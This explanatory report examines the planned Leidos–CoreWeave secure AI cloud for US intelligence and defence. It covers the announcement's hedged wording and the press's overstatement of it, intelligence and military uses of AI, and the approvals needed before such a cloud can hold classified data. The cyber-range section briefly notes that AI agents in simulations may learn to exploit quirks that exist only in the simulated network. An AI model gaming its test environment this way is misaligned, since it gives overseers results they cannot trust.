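# The Leidos and CoreWeave partnership on a secure AI cloud for US national security

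## What did Leidos and CoreWeave announce, and what is signed?

On 30 July 2026, Leidos, a large US government contractor, and CoreWeave, which rents out computers for artificial intelligence, announced plans to jointly offer AI computing for secret government work. The intended users are US intelligence agencies and the Department of War, the US administration's current name for the Department of Defense. The announcement describes intentions and gives no customer, price, site or start date. The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026) reported the same day that the arrangement still depended on unsigned agreements.

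### What an AI cloud is

An AI cloud is computing power for building and running AI models, which customers rent from a provider that owns and operates the machines. Most of the computing happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), which chipmakers first designed to draw images on screens. Drawing images takes many small calculations at once, and large AI models need much the same kind of arithmetic.

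No single GPU can train a large model. A provider therefore puts several in each server, fills a building with servers, and connects them with a network fast enough for thousands of chips to work on one job. The chips have to exchange results at every step of training, so one slow link can delay all of them. Storage also has to supply data fast enough to keep the chips busy. Orchestration software assigns jobs to servers, monitors them for failures, and restarts the work elsewhere when a server breaks down. Commercial customers use these systems over the internet.

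They do training, fine-tuning or inference there. Training creates a model. The software makes predictions about a huge body of text, images or other data, measures the error, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers a model learns), repeating this for weeks or months. Fine-tuning continues this process on a finished model, using a smaller, specialised collection such as one agency's past reports, at a fraction of the cost. Inference is the everyday use of the model. An analyst types a question, and the machines run it through the weights and return an answer without changing the weights.

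Fine-tuning on classified reports can leave traces of them in the weights, so an agency has reason to guard the new weights as closely as the reports. Inference does not change the weights, but the questions and the documents the model reads to answer them may be secret. Training a large model from scratch takes by far the most GPUs in one place. The companies' plan covers all three but does not say how much of each they expect.

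### Secret data and where it may sit

A 2009 executive order defines three US classification levels by the harm a leak could do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Some classified information about intelligence sources, methods or analysis, or derived from them, is further restricted as Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI). Officials divide SCI into compartments, and even a person with a Top Secret clearance needs separate approval for each one. The government keeps Secret data on separate computer networks from Top Secret and SCI data, so a cloud service approved for Secret data is not automatically allowed to hold Top Secret or SCI data.

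People may store and handle SCI only in a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, or SCIF, which can be a room, a floor or a whole building. Its walls, doors, locks and alarms have to meet government standards, visitors leave their phones outside, and an official has to approve the space before anyone brings SCI into it. That approval is called facility accreditation, and it covers only the space. The computers inside need a separate authorization to operate, in which an official accepts in writing the risk of running that particular system. An accredited data centre can therefore contain a cloud that isn't authorized to run.

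Ordinary AI clouds are poorly suited to classified work, which needs cleared staff, a cleared building and no link to the public internet. The Next Web points out that commercial providers built their clouds around large shared regions, capacity that grows and shrinks on demand, and customers who connect over the open internet.

Leidos and CoreWeave call their planned service "sovereign" but never define the term. In Europe it usually means computing that a country controls for itself, out of reach of foreign law. The companies pair it with "dedicated" and apply it to US government workloads, so in this deal it means AI computing used only for US government work. The government would not necessarily own the cloud, because the announcement does not specify who would own the machines and buildings or employ the cleared staff to run them.

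### The two companies

Leidos, of Reston, Virginia, is an integrator, a contractor that combines other firms' products into a system for a government customer. It has more than 50,000 employees and had revenue of about $17.2 billion in the financial year that ended on 2 January 2026. ASDNews (2026) reported that, under a March 2026 contract, Leidos would modernise Cloud One, the US Air Force's cloud platform, for $454.9 million, working with the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Its job is to make those clouds, none of which it owns, work together securely for one customer. Leidos says that US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks, has also chosen it to build a planning platform for the command's operators.

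CoreWeave, founded in 2017 and based in Livingston, New Jersey, went public on Nasdaq in March 2025. *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity* (Gerut, 2026) calls it a neocloud, a newer cloud company whose main business is renting out GPUs for AI. Its customers include Meta, which has committed $21 billion, and the AI developer Anthropic. The company is growing fast but losing money. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026) put its backlog, the revenue it expects from signed contracts, at about $132.5 billion. In October 2025 it launched CoreWeave Federal, which sells AI cloud services to US government agencies and defense contractors.

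Each company has experience the other lacks. CoreWeave runs very large GPU clusters for commercial AI developers, and Leidos has spent decades working on government programmes, many of them secret.

### The release of 30 July

Leidos (2026) issued the joint press release through PR Newswire, and CoreWeave (2026) published it on its website. The companies call secure AI computing reserved for government use "a top government priority", but cite no budget, order or agency request to support this. They plan to bring dedicated AI cloud services to the Department of War and the Intelligence Community, the group of US government bodies that collect and analyse intelligence. The services would use the same technology as the most advanced commercial AI systems, which the companies would adapt to the rules of classified work.

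The division of work is the most concrete part of the announcement. CoreWeave plans to supply its AI cloud platform inside SCIF-accredited data centres, including the servers and their GPUs, networking, storage and orchestration. Leidos is to lead everything between that platform and the agency, including "mission integration" (connecting the AI cloud to the agency's existing systems and procedures), data engineering (getting the agency's data into a form that models can use), cyber operations and delivery to the customer.

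The release lists "secure architecture accreditation support" among Leidos's responsibilities. No contractor can accredit its own system. Leidos can design the system to meet the rules, write the documents and prepare the evidence, but government officials decide whether to accredit it. Benzinga's *CoreWeave Trending After Partnering With Leidos* (2026) omitted the word "support" and described Leidos as leading "secure architecture accreditation", which suggests that the company controls the approval.

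The release lists five "features envisioned", wording that commits the companies to little. They are a classified cloud for training, adjusting, testing and running models; AI tools that help intelligence analysts combine sources and interpret images; cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for rehearsing attacks and defences; synthetic data and simulations for training and planning; and software that connects the central cloud to units in the field with poor or no communications.

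Other verbs in the release are firmer, and the differences between them are the best available guide to how far the plan has come.

| Wording in the release | What it applies to | What it commits the companies to |
|---|---|---|
| "are teaming up" | The partnership itself | Working together, on terms the release does not give |
| "intend to bring" | Dedicated AI cloud services for intelligence and defence | Nothing yet; a statement of purpose |
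| "envisioned" | The five features | Nothing yet; a list of ideas |
| "plans to offer" | CoreWeave's platform in SCIF-accredited data centres | Nothing yet; a plan with no date |
| "will lead" | Leidos's share of the work | A role for Leidos, if there is work to do |
| "expect to accelerate" | Delivery of AI to agencies | Nothing; a forecast |
| "will be designed" | Security controls, audit records and governance of models | A standard for a design that still lies ahead |

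In the release, Sachin Jain, CoreWeave's chief operating officer, says that the company intends to extend its services to "highly secure government environments". Jason O'Connor, who heads the intelligence business at Leidos, goes further. He describes secure AI computing at large scale and adds, "That is what our team will provide to our government partners." This is the closest statement to a promise in the release, but O'Connor gives no date and names no partner. The only completed step in government work that the companies mention is the launch of CoreWeave Federal, which came nine months earlier and did not involve Leidos.

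### What the release leaves out

The release does not name a customer agency, a data centre or any AI model that would run on the cloud. It gives no contract value, no capacity in GPUs or electrical power, no date for a first service and no classification level. The reference to SCIFs implies SCI, the most tightly held material, but a service could start at a lower level and work upward. The release also does not claim a facility accreditation or an authorization to operate for the planned service.

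Some of these gaps would be normal in any announcement about intelligence work, where the customer may not want its name or buildings made public. But national security contractors do publish such details when they have a contract and the customer allows it. The Air Force announcement of March 2026 gave the customer, the programme, the price and the four cloud providers. A cloud company can also announce a finished product before any agency has ordered it. *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (Konkel, 2026) reported that, a month before the CoreWeave deal, Amazon's cloud business launched a service for companies that do classified work and offered US intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits. The Leidos and CoreWeave release announces neither a contract nor a product launch.

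The press has been too confident about CoreWeave's capacity. The Next Web wrote that the company had capacity "to draw on", since its data centres had passed one gigawatt of active power in the first quarter of 2026 and it had contracts for more than 3.5 gigawatts. Twelve days later, its chief executive, Michael Intrator, told investors that "Our near-term capacity remains effectively sold out," as quoted by Gerut. Neither statement is much help in judging capacity for classified computing, because GPUs in an ordinary commercial data centre can't be used for sensitive compartmented information (SCI). The Next Web expected the classified part of the business to be tiny, limited by the amount of accredited space.

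### The sentence about appropriations

According to a sentence near the end of the release, the deployment and architecture of the computing "will be determined by mission requirements and federal appropriation priorities". Most of the coverage left this sentence out.

"Mission requirements" are what an agency says it needs. Searching an agency's own reports with an existing model takes a modest number of GPUs, perhaps in a building the agency already has, while training a large model on satellite images takes a far bigger cluster with more power and cooling. Until an agency states its requirement, the companies cannot know which of these to build, at what classification level, or where.

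"Appropriation" is how Congress gives an agency legal authority to spend money. Federal agencies generally may not commit to spending more than Congress has appropriated, and most of their budgets follow a financial year that starts on 1 October. An agency that likes the proposal may still have to wait for a later budget or take the money from something else. The word "priorities" adds another condition, because the agency and Congress must weigh AI computing against everything else they want to fund.

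The sentence makes the size, design and timing of the service depend on decisions that neither company controls. It also protects them, because CoreWeave does not promise to fill a secure building with GPUs in the hope of attracting an agency, which would be an expensive gamble for a company that already borrows heavily. Either company could still build early at its own risk to be first, but nothing in the release commits them to that.

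### What is signed

The Next Web reports that, according to a CoreWeave filing, the partnership with Leidos depends on definitive agreements that the companies have not yet signed. A definitive agreement is the binding contract that sets terms such as who delivers what, at what price, and who bears the loss if the plan fails. Companies often announce a partnership before signing one, based on a letter of intent or a shorter understanding.

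The exact terms of the filing are unconfirmed. The Next Web paraphrases the condition without quoting it, and doesn't give the filing's title or date. It appears to quote the filing on "mission requirements and federal appropriation priorities", words that are also in the press release, so the filing may be little more than the release with a legal notice attached. The version of the release on CoreWeave's website doesn't include the phrase "definitive agreements" or a forward-looking statement, the legal notice in which listed companies customarily warn investors that plans may not come about.

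The paraphrase also leaves unclear who has yet to sign. The agreements could be between Leidos and CoreWeave, with government agencies, or both. If they are between the two companies, Leidos and CoreWeave announced a division of work before binding themselves to it. Firms that pursue federal work together usually settle in advance which will be the prime contractor, which holds the contract with the agency, and which will work under it as a subcontractor. The release puts Leidos in charge of delivery to the customer, which suggests that Leidos would be the prime contractor, but the release does not specify this. A signed agreement between the two companies would not oblige any agency to buy.

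CoreWeave's $132.5 billion backlog counts revenue from signed contracts, so it should not include this arrangement, which still lacks definitive agreements.

### How the news made the plan sound further along

Much of the coverage presented the companies' plans as settled facts, often by changing a verb. ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos, CoreWeave Partner on Secure AI for National Security Missions* (2026) is the clearest case. The release says that CoreWeave "plans to offer" its platform in SCIF-accredited data centres, but the article says that CoreWeave "will provide" it. The article also says that the combined offering "will include" features that the release describes as envisioned. It omits the release's sentence on appropriations, so readers aren't told that the service depends on money from Congress.

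Intelligence Community News' *Leidos and CoreWeave collaborate* reprinted most of the release and kept the cautious verbs "intend" and "plans". It cut the appropriations sentence and the list of features, which included the word "envisioned". Each remaining line is accurate, but the article reads as though the service is on its way.

Other headlines would mislead someone who didn't read the articles. Benzinga's headline has CoreWeave partnering with Leidos "to Bring AI Cloud to National Security", but the article refers to "planned capabilities". The Next Web used the present tense in its headline, "CoreWeave is taking it to the spies", but explained in the article how little the companies had signed.

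On 31 July, the day after the announcement, Benzinga reported that CoreWeave's shares were up 6.93 per cent, at $79.02. Benzinga linked that day's interest in the shares to the Leidos announcement, but did not show that the announcement caused the rise.

### From August to December 2026

CoreWeave published its next results on 11 August. They covered the quarter that ended on 30 June (CoreWeave, 2026), a month before the partnership was announced, so they could not have included revenue from it. Futurum Group's *CoreWeave Q2 FY 2026* lists Caterpillar, Grammarly and three other companies as new customers, and several more, including Databricks, as expanded relationships. It includes Leidos in neither group and describes the partnership as a "collaboration".

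Web and news searches on 6 December 2026 found no definitive agreement, contract award or deployment under the partnership. The searches did not cover securities filings or federal contract databases. Intelligence agencies keep many of their contracts secret, so the lack of news is weaker evidence than it would be for a commercial deal. On the public evidence, the whole service is still a plan. No agency has said it approved any part of the service, and neither company has said any part is running.

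## What would intelligence and military users do with it?

US agencies already do most of what Leidos and CoreWeave describe, using other companies' systems. The Department of War runs commercial AI models on secret networks, the CIA has used AI to write an intelligence report, and Cyber Command plans operations with software from Leidos. The planned cloud would mainly provide more computing power for this work. The five features in the July release differ widely in how much computing power they need and how well AI performs them today.

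### Training and running models on secret data

The first feature, "Classified AI Cloud Services", covers training, fine-tuning, evaluating, using and monitoring models. Evaluation means testing a model on questions whose answers the agency already knows, before anyone relies on it. Monitoring means checking later that it still works as well, because a model that recognises last year's missile launchers may miss newer ones. In intelligence work the test questions and answers are often secret, so even an agency that only wants to try out a model needs a secure place to run it.

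The number of GPUs needed depends on the task. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token (a word or part of a word). If a model has 400 billion weights and each GPU performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, fine-tuning the model on one billion tokens of an agency's reports, roughly 750 million words, would take 64 GPUs about 26 hours. Those GPUs fit in eight servers and could sit in one secure room. Training the same model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens requires 15,000 times as much arithmetic, which would take the 64 GPUs about 45 years, or 16,000 GPUs about 65 days.

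Inference takes little computation per question, about two operations per weight for each token, but the total grows with the number of users. One GPU at the same speed needs 20 seconds to process a question and supporting documents totaling 10,000 tokens. An agency with 100,000 users who each ask one such question an hour would need about 560 GPUs running continuously, and more in practice, because generating an answer one token at a time uses GPUs less efficiently.

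The military already has classified AI services of this kind. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* (May 2026) announced deals with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. The military uses impact levels to grade how sensitive the data in a cloud service may be. Level 6 covers Secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official label for more sensitive networks. Neither Leidos nor CoreWeave is on the list. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some of the companies had contracts while others were still settling the details. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) said it was unclear how the department would use the tools.

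Officials do complain of a shortage of secure computing, which helps the companies' case. In September, James Mazol, the deputy undersecretary for research and engineering, called it one of the department's biggest challenges. Mazol said the department can't train a model on classified data in commercial data centres (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Mazol's remedy is a programme called AI Arsenal, under which the government would own the data centres and contractors would operate them. The programme was then waiting for money from Congress. CoreWeave usually rents out machines that it operates as its own. The two companies could adapt their offer to government ownership, but the release does not mention AI Arsenal.

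### Help for intelligence analysts

The second feature listed in the release is "Intelligence Analyst Augmentation", software that combines intelligence from several sources, examines imagery and supports decisions. The data is secret because it can reveal how the government got it. A satellite picture shows how sharp the camera is, and a quotation from a private call shows that someone was listening. The work takes many GPUs when an agency wants a model to examine every picture that arrives, instead of the few an analyst has time to open.

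The largest known system of this type is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the department began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. It now combines intelligence with other data for commanders and speeds up targeting. Mazol said in September 2026 that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000. Vincent (2026) reports in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that the Marine Corps has since widened access under expanded licences that took effect on 1 October. The department's AI chief says that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

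Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. These figures all come from officials, and they measure speed and adoption. They don't show how often the software was right about a target, or how many of the strikes would have happened without it.

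It is also unclear how much of the targeting the AI does. Emil Michael, the department's undersecretary and technology chief, said in June that specialists still drew up target lists "independent of AI". According to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), he said AI helps choose when to strike, based on the weather and the positions of US and allied forces. That is consistent with faster targeting if AI saves time on steps other than drawing up the list, but neither official explained how the work is divided between AI and people.

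The CIA has been less open, but its deputy director, Michael Ellis, gave unusual detail in an April speech. GovExec's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reported that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and plans to build AI "coworkers" into its analysis software. They would help to draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards. Ellis said the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but also that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) went further and described a report written with no human involvement. Neither article gives the report's subject, its readers or any measure of its accuracy, so they provide no evidence of its quality.

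Another plausible customer is the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery and maps. In March 2025, its priorities included getting more money for AI computing and building its staff's trust and expertise in AI (Albon, 2025, *Geospatial-intelligence agency aims for more AI resources in 2025*). In July 2026, the agency asked companies to submit ideas on future analysis technology by 10 August (Camden, 2026, *NGA Seeks Industry Input on Future GEOINT Analytic Technologies*). Such a request does not commit the agency to buying anything.

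### One question, from search to checked answer

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether an air-defence unit at a foreign base is preparing to leave. The evidence is spread across satellite pictures, intercepted calls and written reports. A system like the one the release describes might handle the question as follows.

The software first looks up the analyst's clearances and searches only the compartments the analyst may read. If the decisive report is in another compartment, the answer will be incomplete, and the analyst may never learn that anything is missing. A supervisor with wider access is the natural person to check for such gaps.

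A common method for the written reports is retrieval-augmented generation. A model first converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software then converts the question in the same way, picks the passages whose numbers are closest, and passes them to a language model. The search can miss a report that refers to the unit by a code name, so it helps if an analyst who knows the unit also searches by hand under its other names.

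The intercepted calls need more preparation. One model transcribes them and another translates the transcripts into English. An error in a single verb can turn "get ready" into "go", so a linguist has to listen to the original if the answer depends on a particular call.

A vision model meanwhile scans the pictures of the base, draws a box around each object it classifies as a launcher, and gives each box a confidence score. If it counts eight launchers on Monday and five on Thursday, three may have left or may be parked under netting. An imagery analyst should compare the pictures from both days before anyone passes on the count.

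A language model then reads the passages, the translations and the counts, and drafts the answer that the unit has probably begun to move, citing a source for each statement. It can still invent a detail or cite a source that does not support the statement. A second model can check each statement against its source and flag mismatches, though it may make the same mistakes as the first.

A subtler error is double counting, which analysts call circular reporting. A written report may agree with an intercepted call because the report's author relied on that call. The model may count the two as independent confirmations and give a more confident answer than the evidence supports. To catch the error, a person has to find out where each report's information came from, which the report may conceal to protect a source.

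Finally, the analyst reads the sources behind the main judgement, considers other explanations (such as a routine exercise), sets the level of confidence and sends the draft to a reviewer. This takes time, and an analyst with a deadline will be tempted to accept a fluent draft without checking it. Answering this one question has taken six models, which is partly why a service for thousands of analysts needs a large cluster.

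### How well models do analysts' work

Public tests suggest that models are better at finding and sorting material than at reaching a difficult judgement. *CyberThreat-Eval*, published in March 2026, tests models on the work of analysts who use public sources to study computer attacks. It covers three stages: triage (deciding which items deserve attention), a deeper search, and drafting a report. The paper criticises earlier tests for relying on multiple-choice and fact-recall questions, which analysts do not face at work.

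The July 2026 survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* describes an evaluation with those three stages. Models could produce structured drafts during triage and search, but none wrote reports that analysts would accept on complex cases, such as working out who was behind an attack. The survey distinguishes drafting a report from producing verified intelligence, which requires that a reader can trace every claim to a source, the stated confidence matches the evidence, disagreements between sources are visible, and an analyst has checked for errors. None of the research it covers showed a language model fully meeting that standard.

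*GeopoliticalQA* (October 2026) is closer to the work of a national intelligence agency. It contains 415 geopolitical and strategic reports and 5,525 questions that can be answered from them, and it compares grading by several AI models with grading by human experts. The paper introduces the test by saying that it is unclear how reliably current models answer questions from such reports. Answering these questions is easier than the task in the worked example, because an expert has already weighed the evidence and written down the conclusion.

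All of this research uses public or commercial material, whereas secret data is often fragmentary, and some of it comes from people who intend to deceive. But models have improved quickly, so a result from March may understate what a model can do in December. An agency can find out how well a model handles its data only by testing the model on its own past cases.

Agencies may struggle to run such tests or to judge a supplier's claims. For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed officials about buying AI. Some said it was hard to get technical experts, such as data scientists, to evaluate contractors' proposals. Officials also found AI costs hard to understand, and the agencies did not regularly collect and share what they had learned from earlier purchases.

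### Cyber ranges

The military already rehearses attacks and defences on several cyber ranges, or simulated networks, including the Persistent Cyber Training Environment, where Cyber Command's teams train. In their release, the companies propose adding AI that defends a network by itself, AI that ranks weaknesses by urgency, and tests of how AI models perform when someone tries to fool them.

An accurate copy of a military network would show an enemy where to attack, so it is secret. Most of the copy can run on ordinary processors, while the GPUs are for the AI agents, which are programs that use a model to choose and carry out a series of actions. Thousands of simulated attacks might run overnight, with an agent making hundreds of decisions in each. An agent may learn to exploit a quirk that exists only in the copy, so specialists have to replay its best attacks and defences on real equipment.

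Leidos has more to show in cyber operations than in any other use on the list. On 21 October 2026 it announced a five-year, $160 million award from Cyber Command to help plan and coordinate offensive and defensive operations, including the defence of the Department of War's own network. A week later it announced a $99 million prototype agreement to continue developing the command's planning platform. Leidos says the platform has cut mission planning to less than 24 hours "in some cases", but does not say how long planning took before or how many cases there were. In August the company also won a $301 million Army contract to continue earlier work on round-the-clock cyber defence, according to *Leidos Awarded $301M Army Contract for 24/7 Cyber Defense* (Smith, 2026).

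Through these contracts, Leidos has staff who know how the command works and a product its operators use. Leidos did not connect either October award to CoreWeave. It describes the planning platform as modular and open to other companies' technology, so a link to CoreWeave's cloud would be possible, but neither company has announced one.

### Synthetic data and simulation

Synthetic data is data that software generates to train or test a model. If the government has only ten photographs of a new missile launcher, a vision model has too little to learn from. Software can draw the launcher thousands of times, from different angles and in rain, snow or shadow. But the model may learn to recognise the drawings and then fail on photographs, so engineers need to keep some of the real pictures out of training and test the model on them.

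The release also mentions digital twins, which are detailed computer models of specific machines, places or systems. Michael has suggested using AI to build them faster, so that engineers know a weapon will work before anyone makes it. Simulation is already well established. In the Joint Simulation Environment at a naval air station in Maryland, pilots fly simulated F-35 fighters against simulated enemy defences. Such systems are secret because they contain data on how US aircraft perform and estimates of what enemy weapons can do. GPUs draw the scenes and run the AI opponents, and planners need more of them to simulate a battle thousands of times with small changes.

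For operational planning, data may be scarcer than GPUs. Stanley said in September that the department had underestimated how long wars would last and was not good at connecting its supply data from the factory to the front. A simulation of a 180-day war needs that data. Leidos's planned share of the work includes data engineering, so it is more directly relevant to this problem than CoreWeave's.

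### Units in the field

The fifth feature would connect the central cloud to "forward-deployed, disconnected, and tactical environments", such as a ship that has lost its satellite link. The central cluster uses many GPUs to train a model and make a smaller version of it, which a unit in the field runs on a portable computer with only a few GPUs. The unit and the cluster exchange updates when a connection returns. Until then, the unit's copy may be out of date, and an enemy who captures the computer could obtain a model trained on secret reports. People in the field may also have only minutes to check the model's output, compared with hours for an analyst at headquarters.

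The military is also trying to bring AI computing closer to the fighting without Leidos and CoreWeave. Mazol said that AI Arsenal would put computing in the most important regions and in containers close to the fighting, though the programme still lacked funding in September. The Air Force is also trying to run AI near the front line, but Collins (2026), in *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield*, reported that problems with data and security remained. The Air Force's priority is automated multi-level security, which lets one system hold data of different classifications and show each user only what they are allowed to see.

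### What the user counts measure

The department's most-quoted evidence that its staff want AI comes from GenAI.mil, the portal it opened in December 2025. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini there on 31 August 2026. The portal's models may handle sensitive but unclassified data, up to Impact Level 5, so it is a poor guide to demand for classified computing. It does show how fast use can grow once staff have access.

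Michael said that the department had 80,000 AI users in December and that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day" by 12 June. Later that month the Department of War (2026) said that just over 1.6 million people had used GenAI.mil since its launch. Both figures could be right only if almost everyone who had tried the portal used it daily, so Michael's was probably a cumulative total. In September an official reported more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026). The department has 3 million to 3.5 million potential users.

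A large user count does not prove that the software helps. Michael's best example was a report to Congress that would take five hours of staff time instead of 200, but Michael offered it as an illustration and cited no measurement. Two anonymous officials in Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) gave mixed reviews. One refuses to look at work that staff have not put through AI at least once, which raises the user count whether or not the work improves. The other pays for Anthropic's Claude at home and does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. That official said GenAI.mil offered no way to build AI agents, but the department counts hundreds of thousands of agents on the portal, so the two may define "agent" differently.

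### Which models would run there

The release names no model, which leaves three possibilities. An agency could use an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. It could license a model from an AI lab that keeps the weights private. Or it could train its own.

Open-weight models suit a sealed facility because staff can carry the weights in once, fine-tune them on secret data and keep using them whatever the developer later decides. But labs usually keep their strongest models private, and a hostile government can download the same weights and search them for weaknesses. Several of the eight companies in the May agreements, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, have released open-weight models.

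Much of the classified work already uses licensed models. Michael said in September that Maven's users had ChatGPT and Grok, liked the newer ChatGPT better than Anthropic's models, and found Grok much faster than either. Michael was defending the decision to drop Anthropic and gave no test results. The department was replacing Anthropic's models because the company had insisted on limits to their military use, and about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved by 10 September. Michael conceded that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. The CIA's Ellis also wants several suppliers, so a cloud that could run only one lab's models would be hard to sell to the department or the CIA.

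Agencies do train models for narrow tasks. Stanley said the department develops algorithms for Maven and sends them out to users. A model that only finds vehicles in pictures is small enough to train on a modest cluster. A general language model needs far more hardware, 16,000 GPUs in the estimate above, and no agency has announced plans to train one on the Leidos and CoreWeave service. Agencies will most likely use a mix of licensed and open-weight language models, some fine-tuned on secret data, and small models they train themselves.

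Leidos formed a partnership with OpenAI in January 2026, six months before the CoreWeave announcement. OpenAI's models already run on classified military systems, and Leidos could draw on the partnership if an agency asked for them. Running ChatGPT on CoreWeave's machines would still need OpenAI's consent and the government's approval. Even unclassified deployments can be slow. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the portal's version of ChatGPT on 9 February, but staff could not use it until 31 August.

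## What approvals does a commercial AI cloud need before it can hold secrets?

A cloud for sensitive compartmented information (SCI) needs several approvals from different parts of the government, and none can replace another. The company and its staff need security clearances, one official has to accredit the building, and another has to authorize the computers to run. FedRAMP certification and the military's impact levels, which cloud companies advertise most, mainly cover unclassified data.

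| Approval | Who grants it | What it covers | How far it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP certification | FedRAMP, often after a review by one agency | A cloud service for unclassified data | Other agencies can reuse the review but must accept the risk themselves |
| Military provisional authorization | Defense Information Systems Agency | A cloud service at one impact level, up to Secret | Across the military at that level |
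| Facility clearance | Usually the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | The company | To other classified contracts at the same level or below |
| Staff clearance and SCI access | Government security officials | One person | Usually to other agencies, but each compartment needs its own approval |
| SCIF accreditation | The intelligence agency's accrediting official | One physical space | To other agencies using that space, if it has no waivers; never to a new site |
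| Authorization to operate | The agency's authorizing official | One system, on one network, in one environment | Other agencies can reuse the test results but make their own decision |

### FedRAMP and the faster 20x process

FedRAMP, which is part of the General Services Administration (GSA), assesses the security of cloud services that handle the government's unclassified data. Before FedRAMP began in 2011, each agency vetted cloud services itself. On the traditional route, a company writes a security plan, hires an independent assessor and finds an agency willing to sponsor it. The agency reviews the evidence and authorizes its own use of the service. FedRAMP then checks the file and, if satisfied, certifies the service so other agencies can rely on the same review.

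The requirements come from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue maintained by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It lists security controls, or specific safeguards, in 20 families covering subjects such as access rights, audit logs, door locks and suppliers. One control, for example, covers closing a user's account when that person leaves. An agency applies more controls to more sensitive data. Spheron's *FedRAMP GPU Cloud for AI* (2026), a buyer's guide from a company that sells GPU rental, gives the totals as 323 controls for moderate sensitivity and 410 for high.

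FedRAMP changed its labels in 2026. Class A is a new entry level, and Classes B, C and D roughly match the old low, moderate and high levels. FedRAMP also opened a faster process called 20x, which replaces much of the written description with measurable results called "Key Security Indicators". For example, a company might supply data on how quickly it repaired software flaws instead of a paragraph about how it repairs them. A company using 20x also doesn't need a sponsoring agency, which is often the hardest thing for a newcomer to find.

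So far 20x has helped makers of AI software more than companies that rent out GPUs. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reported that the AI search company Perplexity was the first to earn a Class C certificate under the full 20x rules. ChatGPT has a Class C certificate from the earlier pilot. Nobody had a Class D certificate under 20x by early November, and Spheron says the Class D pilot was due between October 2026 and March 2027. The first Class A certificate came more than 17 months after FedRAMP announced 20x. On 22 November FedRAMP counted 557 certified services, 37 of them certified through 20x.

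No class of FedRAMP certificate permits classified work. FedRAMP examines a service as it runs in ordinary data centres, with internet connections and staff who may have no clearance. Moving the same software into a sealed building changes the network, the staff and the physical protection, so an agency has to assess what is effectively a new system.

An intelligence agency doesn't have to wait for FedRAMP either. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, sets their rules for approving computer systems in a directive known as ICD 503. The current version, *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, does not require a FedRAMP certificate. CoreWeave could therefore supply an authorized SCI system without one. FedRAMP would still give it a head start, because much of the evidence would also be useful to an intelligence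 agency's assessors.

### The military's impact levels

The Department of War adds its own rules in the Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide, which sorts data into four levels by sensitivity. They are numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6 because the department merged Level 1 into Level 2 and Level 3 into Level 4. Level 2 is for public and other low-risk data. Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, such as personnel records or export-controlled drawings. Level 5 covers more sensitive unclassified data, including some that belongs to national security systems. Level 6 is for Secret data.

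The Defense Information Systems Agency grants a cloud service a provisional authorization at one of these levels. It is provisional because a military organisation must still authorize its own software before putting it on the cloud. None of the four levels covers Top Secret data or SCI.

A company can reuse its FedRAMP work when it seeks military customers, but it still needs a separate approval. According to Cloudflare's *Serving the most critical missions*, the internet security company had just earned FedRAMP's top class, with NIST as its sponsor, and was only then setting out to obtain Level 4. It planned to build on the systems it had developed for FedRAMP. CoreWeave would face the same sequence if it wanted unclassified military customers, and Level 6 would also require a separate Secret environment.

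### Clearing the company and its staff

A facility clearance is the government's finding that a company can be trusted with classified information. Despite its name, it concerns the company's ownership and management more than its buildings. Leidos must already have one, since it does classified work for Cyber Command and others.

To apply for a facility clearance, a company needs a sponsor, which can be an agency or a contractor that already has a clearance. The sponsor must show that the company needs classified information for a particular piece of government work. Leidos could sponsor CoreWeave as a subcontractor. But until an agency asks for the planned service, Leidos may struggle to show that need unless it can point to another contract, and the partnership could stall at this first approval.

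Investigators look closely at foreign ownership, control or influence. The company has to declare foreign shareholders with 5 per cent or more, foreign citizens on its board, debts to foreign lenders and substantial foreign income. If the influence is serious, the government may require a remedy, such as putting cleared US citizens in charge of the classified business and excluding the foreign owner from it. CoreWeave would have a lot to declare or rule out, because its shares trade publicly, it borrows heavily and it has data centres in Europe. None of this disqualifies it. Many large defence contractors are listed companies with customers abroad.

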